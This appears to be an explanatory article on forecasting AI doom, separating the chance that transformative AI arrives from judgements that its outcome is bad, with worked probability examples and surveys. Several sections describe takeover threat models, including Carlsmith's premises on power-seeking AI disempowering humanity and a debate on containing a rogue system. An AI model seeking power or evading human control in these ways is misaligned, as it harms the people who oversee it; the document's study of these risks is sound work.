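# Conditional forecasts of AI doom: separating the chance that transformative AI arrives from the chance that its outcome is judged bad

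## Event, outcome and verdict: the three parts of a forecast of doom

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence will end in disaster for humanity. In probability theory, P(X) stands for the probability of X. The term probably began as shorthand on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, where a commenter used it in 2009. It spread to newspapers and podcasts in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and several well-known AI researchers began warning publicly about the technology. "What's your P(doom)?" is now a common interview question, and public figures' answers have ranged from under 0.01% to over 99%.

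Many people who forecast AI doom don't say what they mean by doom. For some it means that every human dies. Others include disempowerment, where humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. Some assume that somebody will build very powerful AI and estimate the danger if that happens, while others account for the chance that nobody ever does. The time frame may be a decade or a century. So two people who both say 10% may be estimating the chances of very different things.

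A forecast of doom combines an event, an outcome and a verdict. The event is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Surveys often cover a related event instead, such as the arrival of "artificial general intelligence" or "high-level machine intelligence", and their figures apply only to that event. The outcome is what the world is like afterwards, described without calling it good or bad. The verdict is a judgement that the outcome is bad, which requires a judge and a standard. Evidence about technology, economics and politics helps in forecasting the event and the outcome, but it helps much less with the verdict, because two people can know exactly what will happen and still disagree about whether it is bad.

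### Conditional and joint probability

Write T for the arrival of transformative AI. The conditional probability P(bad | T), read "the probability of bad given T", is the probability of a bad outcome on the assumption that T has happened. The joint probability P(T and bad) is the probability that both things happen. Multiplication connects them:

P(T and bad) = P(T) × P(bad | T)

Someone who says "if we build it, there's a one in four chance it goes badly" has given a conditional probability. Someone who says "there's a one in five chance that AI ruins everything this century" has probably given a joint one. The joint probability can't exceed the conditional one. The two are nearly equal when transformative AI is almost certain to arrive, but the joint probability is much smaller when its arrival is unlikely.

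Decision analysts draw this sort of calculation as a tree. SmartOrg's textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) uses the example of a semi-fictional instrument maker, Positronics, that has bid $500,000 for a contract and doesn't know what its one competitor will bid or what its own production costs will be. The staff give a 35% chance that the competitor bids below $500,000 and a 25% chance that costs come in below $300,000, so the path where both happen has a probability of 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875. With three ranges for the bid and three for the cost, the tree has nine such paths, and their probabilities sum to 1. Analysts break the problem up this way because people can sensibly estimate one branch at a time, but would find it much harder, and perhaps impossible, to estimate the joint probabilities directly.

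Two features of that tree carry over to AI. First, the branches at each fork must be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so exactly one of them happens. Second, profit, which is what Positronics cares about, is calculated by a formula once the staff know the competitor's bid and their own costs, so it involves no further uncertainty and isn't a branch. In a forecast of doom, the verdict takes the place of profit. It is a judgement of the world, made once the facts are known. Everyone at Positronics accepts the same formula for profit, but a society has no agreed formula for the verdict because, as SmartOrg notes of societal decisions, different groups hold conflicting sets of values.

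With o standing for each possible outcome, the full sum is:

P(bad) = P(T) × Σ [ P(o | T) × P(judged bad | o) ] + P(not T) × P(bad | not T)

The Σ adds up, over all outcomes, each outcome's probability multiplied by the probability that the judge calls it bad. This assumes that the verdict depends only on the outcome, not on how the world got there. Someone who cares how humans lost control would have to include that history in the description of the outcome. If the judge has a fixed standard, P(judged bad | o) is 0 or 1. It lies in between when the judge is undecided, or when the judge is a future person whose opinion the forecaster has to guess.

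People tend to forget the last term, the bad futures without transformative AI. A fairly weak AI system might help someone engineer a pathogen, and a forecaster could reasonably count the resulting disaster as AI doom. But transformative AI might also not arrive because a nuclear war has destroyed the chip factories. That future is bad too, but it belongs in the total only if "bad" covers disasters from every cause.

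The nuclear case also shows why a conditional probability doesn't measure the effect of T. P(bad | T) describes the worlds in which T happens, and those worlds may differ from the others in many other ways, such as having avoided a war or hurried their research. Subtracting P(bad | not T) from P(bad | T) therefore doesn't give the harm done by AI. For a similar reason, SmartOrg reads an arrow between two uncertainties as "is relevant to" and discourages the older word "influences", which suggests a cause where there may be none.

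### Two judges who agree on every fact

Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both give transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving. They also agree that, if it arrives, there is a 5% chance of human extinction, a 20% chance that AI rules over living and prosperous humans, and a 75% chance of anything else. Anna counts only extinction as bad, while Ben also counts AI rule.

| | Probability given T | Anna's verdict | Ben's verdict |
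|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | bad | bad |
| AI rule over living, prosperous humans | 20% | not bad | bad |
| Anything else | 75% | not bad | not bad |
| **Conditional probability of a bad outcome** | | **5%** | **25%** |
| **Joint probability of T and a bad outcome** | | **4%** | **20%** |

Anna's joint figure is 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%, and Ben's is 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%. If both also think that a future without T has a 1% chance of being bad, that adds 0.20 × 0.01, or 0.2 percentage points, and their totals come to 4.2% and 20.2%. Neither knows a relevant fact that the other lacks, so sharing evidence would not remove the fivefold difference between their joint figures. But a reader who saw only their P(doom) values would naturally assume that Ben, the apparent pessimist, knows of some danger that Anna has overlooked.

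A third forecaster, Clara, accepts all the same probabilities but is unsure whether AI rule would be bad, and puts the chance that it would be at 50%. Her conditional figure is 5% + (0.5 × 20%) = 15%, and her joint figure is 12%. The joint figure reflects uncertainty about both the future and her own values. Better evidence about AI could reduce her uncertainty about the future, but it would barely change her doubts about the value of a comfortable life under AI rule.

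Two forecasters can also give the same joint figure while disagreeing about both of its parts. A fourth forecaster might think that T has only a 25% chance of arriving but an 80% chance of killing everyone if it does. Her joint figure is 20%, the same as Ben's. Ben expects transformative AI and thinks it would probably leave humans alive, while she doubts it will arrive and thinks it would probably kill everyone. They would presumably want different government policies, which readers couldn't tell from the joint figure alone.

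A joint figure can also rise without anybody becoming more worried about what follows T. If Ben had started with P(T) at 50% and his conditional figure at 25%, his joint figure would have been 12.5%. If impressive new AI systems then persuaded him to raise P(T) to 80%, his joint figure would rise to 20% while his conditional figure stayed the same. A journalist tracking his P(doom) would report growing alarm, although Ben had only come to think T was more likely.

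The 75% for "anything else" is a weak spot in the example. A catch-all branch makes the list of outcomes exhaustive, as the mathematics requires, but it may include a utopia, a long stagnation and a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. Anna and Ben both judged the whole branch "not bad" without considering its outcomes separately. A more careful list would split the branch, and each split would add an outcome that needs a verdict.

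### The clarity test

Decision analysts usually prefer to state probabilities as numbers because people interpret words differently. At Positronics, the head of marketing says it is "quite likely" that the competitor will bid higher. He means a 60 to 80% chance, but the president takes him to mean 90 to 95% and is disturbed to learn of the difference. P(doom) has the opposite problem, because it attaches a precise number to the vague word "doom".

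Decision analysts use the clarity test to catch vague terms. Howard's *Decision Analysis* (1988), an overview of the discipline, describes it as a way to make sure we know what we are talking about, whatever we then say about it. The test imagines a clairvoyant who can answer any question of fact, including facts about the future, but who has no expertise and no powers of analysis. A question is clear if she can answer it without asking for clarification. SmartOrg's textbook, which calls this the clairvoyance test, applies it to "production costs in the year 2010". The clairvoyant would need to ask whether to use today's dollars or 2010 dollars, and whether to include depreciation and fixed costs. The textbook warns that the test is surprisingly difficult to pass, even for ordinary quantities like this one.

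A forecasting question's resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether it ends in yes or no. They should be clear enough that a clairvoyant, who can see the future, could answer the question without making a judgment call. For example, a clairvoyant could answer "Will the number of living humans fall below 5,000 at any time before 1 January 2100?" by counting people. The criteria could also specify whether a digital copy of a person counts as a living human.

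A clairvoyant who knew every fact about the future still could not answer "Will the future be bad?" without a standard for judging it. She would have to decide whose interests count, what to compare the future with, and whether long and comfortable lives make up for having no say in how the world is run. Choosing that standard means making the judgement that her answer was supposed to report.

The phrase "because of AI" makes many otherwise clear questions ambiguous. Suppose that two countries go to war over chip factories, automated weapons do much of the killing, and a famine then kills most of the survivors. Did AI cause those deaths? The clairvoyant can recite the whole sequence of events, but she can't do the analysis needed to assign blame. A question about extinction *from AI* therefore needs a rule about causes as well as the number.

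A verdict can pass the clairvoyant test if the question names the judge. One such question is "Will a majority of a panel, chosen in a specified way and meeting in 2100, vote that the arrival of AI was a disaster?" A clairvoyant could answer it by reading the panel's minutes, so the verdict has become an event. But the forecaster is now predicting the panel's opinion, which may differ from the truth about whether the outcome was bad, if there is such a truth. It may also differ for troubling reasons. For instance, the AI systems of 2100 might have a say in who sits on the panel.

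A question can also be clear even if people couldn't record every possible answer. The clairvoyant could tell whether humans had gone extinct, so that question has a definite answer, but if the answer is yes, nobody will be left to record it.

### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

"Existential catastrophe" is the usual technical substitute for "doom". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the concept its standard form in *Existential Risks* (2002), which defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". About a decade later he revised the wording to cover the *premature* extinction of such life, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for *desirable* future development. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more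 briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord explains that nearly complete destruction also counts and that he leaves the thresholds vague on purpose, as quoted in a post comparing the definitions for the research group Convergence Analysis.

Both definitions are wider than extinction, and the extra width is where the verdict gets in. The clairvoyant can say whether intelligent life from Earth has died out. She can't say whether a loss was "drastic" or a development "desirable". Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, give a case that shows the strain. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. Is that an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense? It seems wrong to say no, because it is just the kind of thing people want to avoid when they try to avoid existential catastrophes.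 But it is very odd to say yes if humanity does later escape and recover, since then the loss wasn't permanent. A clairvoyant could at least look ahead and see whether anyone gets out. The people living under the regime couldn't, and for them the question would stay open for as long as the regime lasted. (Cotton-Barratt and Ord would define the catastrophe by a large loss of *expected* value instead, which removes the oddity and leaves "large" and "value" for somebody to fill in.)

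Ord's definition of catastrophe covers more than physical destruction. As Convergence Analysis points out, the catastrophe may be slow, or may happen without anyone noticing it. If humanity could become vastly better than it is now, locking in the present state of civilisation would count. So would a future in which people deliberately replaced themselves with machines and failed to realise that the machines felt nothing. However, a second Convergence Analysis post, *Are existential risks just about humanity*, quotes Ord saying that his focus on humanity isn't meant to exclude the value of successors to *Homo sapiens*. Humans could therefore disappear with little being lost. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" raises the same issue more directly, since an AI built on Earth would seem to fit it.

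Two careful readers of Ord could disagree about whether the 20% branch, where AI rules over living and prosperous humans, is an existential catastrophe. One would say it is, because humanity can no longer choose its own course and has therefore lost most of its potential. The other would say it depends on what the AI does over the next million years. Agreeing to forecast "existential catastrophe" would therefore not settle Anna and Ben's difference, because they would still disagree about what counts as losing humanity's "potential".

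Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend that, for ordinary purposes, people say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction, and Convergence Analysis agrees. This is good advice, but interviewers who ask for a P(doom) mostly ignore it.

### Rewarding an honest number

Clear questions matter partly because they allow forecasts to be scored. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes how hard it is to prove a vague prediction wrong. "Might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context, and a forecaster whose prediction seems to have failed can always say that the event nearly happened or will happen eventually. The paper's remedy is the forecasting tournament. In the one that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013, rival teams gave probabilities on more than 200 questions, on topics such as oil prices and changes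 of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe, and the organisers compared each probability with what happened.

A scoring rule is the formula that makes the comparison. That tournament used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the result x, where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 20% earns 0.04 if the event fails to happen and 0.64 if it happens.

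A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is proper, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of some event.

- If she says 20%, she expects a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16.
- If she says 5%, to sound calm, she expects 0.2 × 0.9025 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.1825.
- If she says 50%, to sound the alarm, she expects 0.25.

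If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Other formulas that look just as reasonable lack this property. If the organisers used the absolute difference between p and the outcome x, the same forecaster, who believes the probability is 20%, would expect a score of 0.32 for saying 20% and 0.20 for saying 0%. She would therefore get a lower, and so better, expected score by claiming that the event was impossible.

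The Brier score needs an outcome x, though, and a forecast of doom may never get one. If T never arrives, a conditional forecast of P(bad | T) can't be scored. If T does arrive, somebody has to decide whether x is 0 or 1. Suppose a forecaster put P(bad | T) at 25%, and the world ends up under AI rule with its people alive and well. If Anna scores the forecast, she enters a 0 and it gets 0.0625. If Ben scores it, he enters a 1 and it gets 0.5625, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts on a question that has been settled, but it can't settle whether the outcome was bad. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the general problem as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Forecasters can get quick, objective scores on short-run questions whose bearing on existential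 risk is doubtful, while the questions people care about may take decades to resolve, if they resolve at all.

### Four views on how to ask

People who have thought about these difficulties have come to four different views of how to put the question.

Forecasters should give separate probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI and for what follows it, so that readers don't mistake a disagreement about timing for one about danger.

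Another proposal is to replace the word "bad" with a measurable threshold. The economist Ezra Karger and his colleagues took a step in this direction by splitting "existential catastrophe" into one set of questions about extinction and another about catastrophic risk, as he explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

A rival view is that people want to know the verdict, so forecasters should be asked for it directly, even though it is not completely clear what "existential catastrophe" means (Greaves, 2023, *Concepts of existential catastrophe*).

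The most sceptical view is that no single probability of doom is worth having, and that people should stop asking for one.

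## The view that the event and its outcome should be forecast separately

Suppose two people both give a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives this century and ends badly. One multiplies a 25% chance of arrival by a 40% chance of disaster given arrival, while the other multiplies 80% by 12.5%. Advocates of separate forecasts say these two people disagree about nearly everything that matters for action, and simple arithmetic supports this claim.

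A treaty that cut the chance of arrival by 20 percentage points and changed nothing else would remove 8 points of risk by the first person's estimates and 2.5 by the second's. Safety research that halved the conditional probability of a bad outcome would remove 5 points for each of them. So the first should prefer the treaty and the second the research, even though their estimates of the overall risk are the same.

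In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century. He has explained in an interview that he gives about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about an 80% chance that humanity survives the transition still in charge of its future. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. This separates the event from its outcome, but the 20% still combines the outcome (humans lose control) with the verdict that it is a catastrophe. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano goes further and gives separate estimates for several outcomes.

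### The paired questions of two prize contests

Two funders have run prize contests that treat AI's arrival and its outcome as separate questions. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund gave 15% to the contest's conditional proposition that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is developed by 2070, "humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential" because of "loss of control of AGI". He gave 20% to AGI being developed by January 1, 2043, and 60% to it being developed by January 1, 2100. He meant these as odds at which he would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against.

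Anyone who moved the 15% down to 7% or up to 35% would earn $500,000, and anyone who moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn the full $1.5 million. FTX filed for bankruptcy while the contest was still open, and Beckstead, who had resigned, wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making foundation, ran a smaller successor with $225,000 in prizes. Its first question was "What is the probability that AGI is developed by January 1, 2043?" The second asked entrants to assume "AGI being developed by 2070" and give the probability "that humanity will suffer an existential catastrophe", again with a stated cause, "loss of control over an AGI system". Entrants had to pick one question. Although the judges shared an employer and a reading list, their own answers ranged from about 10% to about 45% on the first question and from about 5% to about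 50% on the second.

Forecasts of arrival and outcome can be multiplied to give a joint probability only if they use the same date, and in both contests the dates differ. The arrival question covers AGI by 2043, while the outcome question is conditional on AGI by 2070. Beckstead's figures do allow a range. His chance of AGI by 2070 must lie between his 20% for 2043 and his 60% for 2100, so his joint probability of AGI by 2070 and a catastrophe must lie between 3% and 9%.

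### Carlsmith's six premises

The most detailed attempt to split a forecast of AI catastrophe into parts is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith assigns a probability to each of six premises, with 2070 as the deadline, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The premises concern what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve.

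Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters (generalists selected for accurate records on short-run questions), later asked them about the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives their median answers as of May 2023. The running products below show the probability left after each premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
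|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
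| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith rounded his result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10%. Doubling either of his 40% figures alone would have raised his original result above 10%.

The superforecasters gave catastrophe a lower total probability than Carlsmith did, but they thought powerful AI was more likely and harder to align. If premises 1 and 2 stand in for the arrival of the technology, Carlsmith gives a 52% chance of arrival and a 10% chance of catastrophe after it, while the superforecasters' medians imply 72% and 0.3%. Most of the gap comes from premise 5. The superforecasters apparently expect expensive failures that people then bring under control.

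The sixth premise, unlike the other five, is a value judgment. It assumes that machines have taken over and humans have permanently lost power, and nothing further has to happen for it to be true. Carlsmith calls it substantially a matter of philosophy or ethics, and gives this as another reason not to defer to the superforecasters' 40%. If they had accepted his 95%, the product of their six probabilities would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%. That reduction, more than half of the remaining risk, comes entirely from a moral opinion, or at least doubt about one, and a good record of forecasting elections and oil prices is little evidence of skill at judging moral questions.

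Some of the earlier premises would fail the clairvoyant's test too. She could add up a trillion dollars of damage, but she would have to ask what counts as a "strong" incentive or as "much harder." Carlsmith admits that his claims are imprecise and calls his probabilities highly unstable.

Still, the chain helped people see where they disagreed. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) told Carlsmith that his two main objections concerned humanity's ability to correct misbehaving systems and the final judgement of the outcome. On correction, he argued that rivals would keep a power-seeking AI in check, just as other countries contain China, which he described as a misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people. He added that governments could cut off a rogue system's supply of computer chips, if necessary by firing missiles at its data centres.

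Carlsmith replied that AI systems could hold one another in check while humans fell behind all of them, just as chimpanzees lost control of their fate even though no single human has taken over the world. He traced the disagreement to whether people who can't build aligned systems could stay competitive by other means, such as cybersecurity and control over chips, which he thought would be a temporary fix at best. That question is a crux because its answer would change both men's estimates, and they would have had a hard time finding it by comparing their totals.

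### The multiple-stage objection

Many people who think AI is very dangerous distrust this way of estimating. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named the problem the "multiple-stage fallacy" about a decade ago. In Yudkowsky's account, which Max Harms quotes in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, people update too little as they assume each stage in turn. They overlook other routes to the same result that don't require every stage to be true. They also avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can drive the product towards zero.

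The failure to update is probably the hardest to notice. To estimate the probability of premise 5, a forecaster must imagine a world in which aligned systems really were much harder to build, companies deployed misaligned ones anyway, and those systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. People in that world have been less competent, or less lucky, than we would hope. A forecaster who pictures today's world with one bad event added will give too low a number.

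Nate Soares, MIRI's president, objected that Carlsmith had treated the risk as a conjunction, in which everything must go wrong, when it might be more natural to see many separate ways for things to go wrong. The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a similar complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith asks what it takes to reach a catastrophe, and Lifland would rather ask what it takes to reach a state where catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. This choice of end point can affect the forecast more than knowledge of AI does. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen and a cautious forecaster gives each one 80%, the chance of catastrophe is 33%. If the same forecaster instead lists five things that safety requires and gives each of those 80%, the chance of safety is 33% and the chance of catastrophe is 67%. Harms gives a less serious example, in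 which humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. If 99% feels about right for any one year, the chance of dying at some point in the century is 63%.

Carlsmith answered the objection in the discussion under his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He accepted that long chains of premises can mislead, but pointed out that a single direct estimate can hide how many things have to go wrong together. He didn't think the solution was to stop breaking claims into parts. He had added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and also in reverse, as an argument that the catastrophe would not happen. He thought almost any route to this kind of catastrophe would have to satisfy his last three premises. His second and third premises were more likely to leave some routes out, since somebody might, for example, build dangerous systems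 out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk.

If they made up exactly half, the true figure would be double his product. That is a large correction for a forecast, but it is small compared with his own uncertainty range of 0.1% to 40%. Another participant, who had forecasting experience, wrote that breaking a question into steps often improves geopolitical forecasts because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. The longest chain he could remember using had four steps.

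The superforecasters' answers offer a partial test. Their overall probability that all six premises are true was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. That looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, but some of the gap could arise without faulty reasoning, because the product of the medians needn't equal the median of the products. For example, three forecasters might assign two premises probabilities of 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

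On a separate question, the superforecasters gave a still higher estimate, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070. They gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so the chance of both is 2.4%. The later deadline and broader wording must explain some of the rise from 1%, though it is hard to say how much. These forecasters' estimates seem to depend a good deal on how the question is asked.

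The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog gives a more recent chain of five stages, which Harms quotes. He estimates a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, and a 30% chance that better methods fail as well. He then gives a 40% chance that no near miss leads people to shut the systems down, and an 80% chance that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone. The product is 2.6%, a level of risk he calls insane to accept.

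The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had avoided it by assuming at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms doubts that saying so is enough, and the three middle figures look vulnerable to the fallacy. If ordinary training fails because power-seeking is hard to detect, better methods may well fail for the same reason, and near misses may also go unnoticed. Raising the three figures from 30%, 30% and 40% to 50%, 50% and 60% would increase the product to 11%, and most readers wouldn't find any of those numbers extreme. The 2.6% also leaves out deliberate misuse of AI, which the blogger thinks is more dangerous and puts at about 8%.

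He was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, whose title is a purely conditional claim. Harms, who works at MIRI and defends the book, insists on this. Yudkowsky and Soares call the conditional "an easy call" but don't say the same about whether humanity will build superintelligence soon. "We predict conditional doom, but also conditional hope", Harms writes, because people could still agree not to build it. Someone who accepted the title's claim at 95% and gave a worldwide ban an even chance of holding permanently would have a P(doom) of about 48%. If the ban looked likelier to hold, their P(doom) would fall, although they would be just as sure that building superintelligence would kill everyone. Harms complains that a reviewer who says "we might stop" and reports a low P(doom) has mixed a policy choice into a single vague number.

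Separating the two forecasts does clarify this dispute. The blogger's conditional figure is 2.6% ÷ 0.9, or about 2.9%, while the book's is close to certainty. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens after superintelligence arrives, rather than whether it will arrive.

### Which event is the condition?

A conditional forecast needs a fixed condition, but the arrival of transformative AI is hard to define. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) illustrates the problem. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and experts forecast and debate catastrophic risks. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares the superforecasters' answers under several definitions. The two lines for 2070 and the 3% come from a survey after the tournament.

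| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2100 | 75% |
| One AI system passes four set tests, including a two-hour Turing test and an old Atari game | 2060 | 50% |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or causes a comparably profound transformation | 2070 | 13% |
| World output in some year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15% | 2070 | 3.8% |
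| The same growth in output | 2100 | 2.75% in the tournament, 3% in the later survey |

The last two lines contradict each other. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the later deadline can't have the lower probability. If every individual had answered consistently, the median for 2100 would be at least as high as the median for 2070. The AI experts in the survey did worse, with 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100. The 2070 question introduced the growth as a definition of "transformative AI", while the 2100 question asked only about output. Perhaps the mention of AI made rapid growth easier to imagine.

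The definition of transformative AI can matter more to a conditional forecast than anything else. Suppose a forecaster puts the joint probability of arrival and disaster by 2100 at 1% and, for simplicity, that every disaster she has in mind would satisfy whichever definition she uses. If the condition is that Bostrom affirms AGI, her conditional probability is 1% ÷ 75%, or 1.3%. If the condition is 15% growth, it is 1% ÷ 3%, or 33%. She could truthfully give either figure as the chance that transformative AI, if it arrives, ends in disaster.

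Expert surveys have the same difficulty. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that in the latest large survey, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, where machines outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap may reflect the time businesses take to adopt a technology once it exists, but Sarma and colleagues also note that different framings of the *same* definition can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. A forecast conditional on full automation by 2070 covers futures in which society hands over its work unusually quickly. These may be more dangerous than futures in which machines are able to do the work but have not necessarily taken it over.

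One way to decide whether AGI has arrived is to let a panel vote. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, asked its panel how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. The experts' median year was 2050. With this kind of question, forecasters have to predict the panel's opinion about capability as well as the technology itself, as they do when a panel votes on whether the outcome was bad.

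Without a vote or some other fixed rule, people could examine the same system and disagree about whether it meets the condition. Suppose a company releases a model that passes a demanding test with the help of the company's own software but fails it under standard conditions. Some experts might call the model AGI and others might not, so a forecast conditioned only on "AGI" would have no agreed starting date.

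The condition can also include part of the outcome. The Future Fund counted AGI as developed if AI caused a transformation as profound as one in which programs could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. It added that AGI would automatically count as developed if AI caused human extinction or drastically limited humanity's potential. Suppose there is a 40% chance of AI that can do every job, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and a further 4% chance that a weaker system escapes control and kills everyone first. On the economic definition alone, the conditional probability of catastrophe is 10%. With the addition, the chance of meeting the condition is 44% and the total chance of catastrophe is 8%, so the conditional probability rises to about 18%. The increase comes entirely from counting disasters without transformative AI as disasters with it.

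### Arrival dates and causes

Even when the condition is clear, P(bad | T) averages over every date on which T might happen. Two forecasters, Dana and Eric, both give transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. They also agree that it would have a 30% chance of ending badly if it came before 2040, when people had barely prepared, and a 10% chance if it came later. Dana gives early arrival a 20% chance and late arrival 60%, while Eric gives early arrival 60% and late arrival 20%.

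Dana's joint probability is (0.20 × 30%) + (0.60 × 10%) = 12%, and Eric's is (0.60 × 30%) + (0.20 × 10%) = 20%. Dividing each by 80% gives conditional probabilities of 15% and 25%. Dana and Eric disagree only about timing, but anyone who asked them for P(T by 2100) and P(bad | T by 2100), as this view recommends, would conclude that they agreed about arrival and disagreed about danger. Asking for the conditional probability separately for several periods would avoid this mistake, but it requires more questions and perhaps produces worse answers, since each gets less thought.

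The average also includes a guess about what people will do before T arrives. A forecaster who expects a great deal of safety research by then will give a lower figure than one who asks what would happen if T arrived tomorrow, though both might label their answers "P(bad | T)".

The more serious limit concerns using these forecasts to decide what to do. As the nuclear war example showed, P(bad | T) doesn't measure the effect of T, which is easy to forget when comparing early and late arrival. Suppose transformative AI is certain to arrive eventually, and tends to arrive early when governments race each other and late when they cooperate.

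| | Share of worlds | Chance of early arrival | Bad if early | Bad if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments cooperate | 50% | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Governments race | 50% | 80% | 40% | 38% |

Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have early arrival: 100 with cooperation, of which 10 end badly, and 400 with racing, of which 160 end badly. That makes P(bad | early) 170 out of 500, or 34%. The 500 worlds with late arrival are mostly cooperative, and 70 of them end badly, so P(bad | late) is 14%. In either row of the table, delay cuts the risk by only 2 points. The rest of the 20-point difference arises because cooperation is more common in the worlds with late arrival, and a delay wouldn't create that cooperation. A minister who saw those two forecasts might wrongly expect a delay to cut the risk by the full 20 points.

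If late arrival were slightly *more* dangerous in both rows, at 12% and 42%, P(bad | late) would be 18%. Delay would then increase the risk whether governments raced or cooperated, yet the conditional forecasts would still make it look strongly advisable. Conditional prediction markets, where traders bet on an outcome assuming some event occurs, have the same weakness.

Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend asking how forecasts differ under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. This helps only if forecasters treat the scenario as an intervention. Forecasters asked "What is the risk if governments agree to a ten-year delay?" may picture a world in which governments are more cooperative. Asking "What would a ten-year delay do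 to the risk if governments remained as hostile as they are now?" isolates the effect of the delay. Statisticians write P(bad | delay) for the quantity in the first question and P(bad | do(delay)) for the kind of quantity sought in the second. Decision-makers need the second kind to choose an action, but nobody can observe what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

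## The view that "bad" should be replaced by a measurable threshold

Separating arrival from outcome leaves the word "bad" in the question about outcome. Some forecasters would replace it with a count, usually of deaths or survivors. Anna and Ben disagreed about whether AI rule over prosperous humans would be bad, but both can estimate the chance that fewer than 5,000 people will be alive in 2100 without deciding what makes a future good. If their estimates differ, they disagree about what will happen, and evidence might bring them closer.

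### The tournament's two lines

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers gave prizes for well-argued reasons and, for forecasts about dates after 2030, rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

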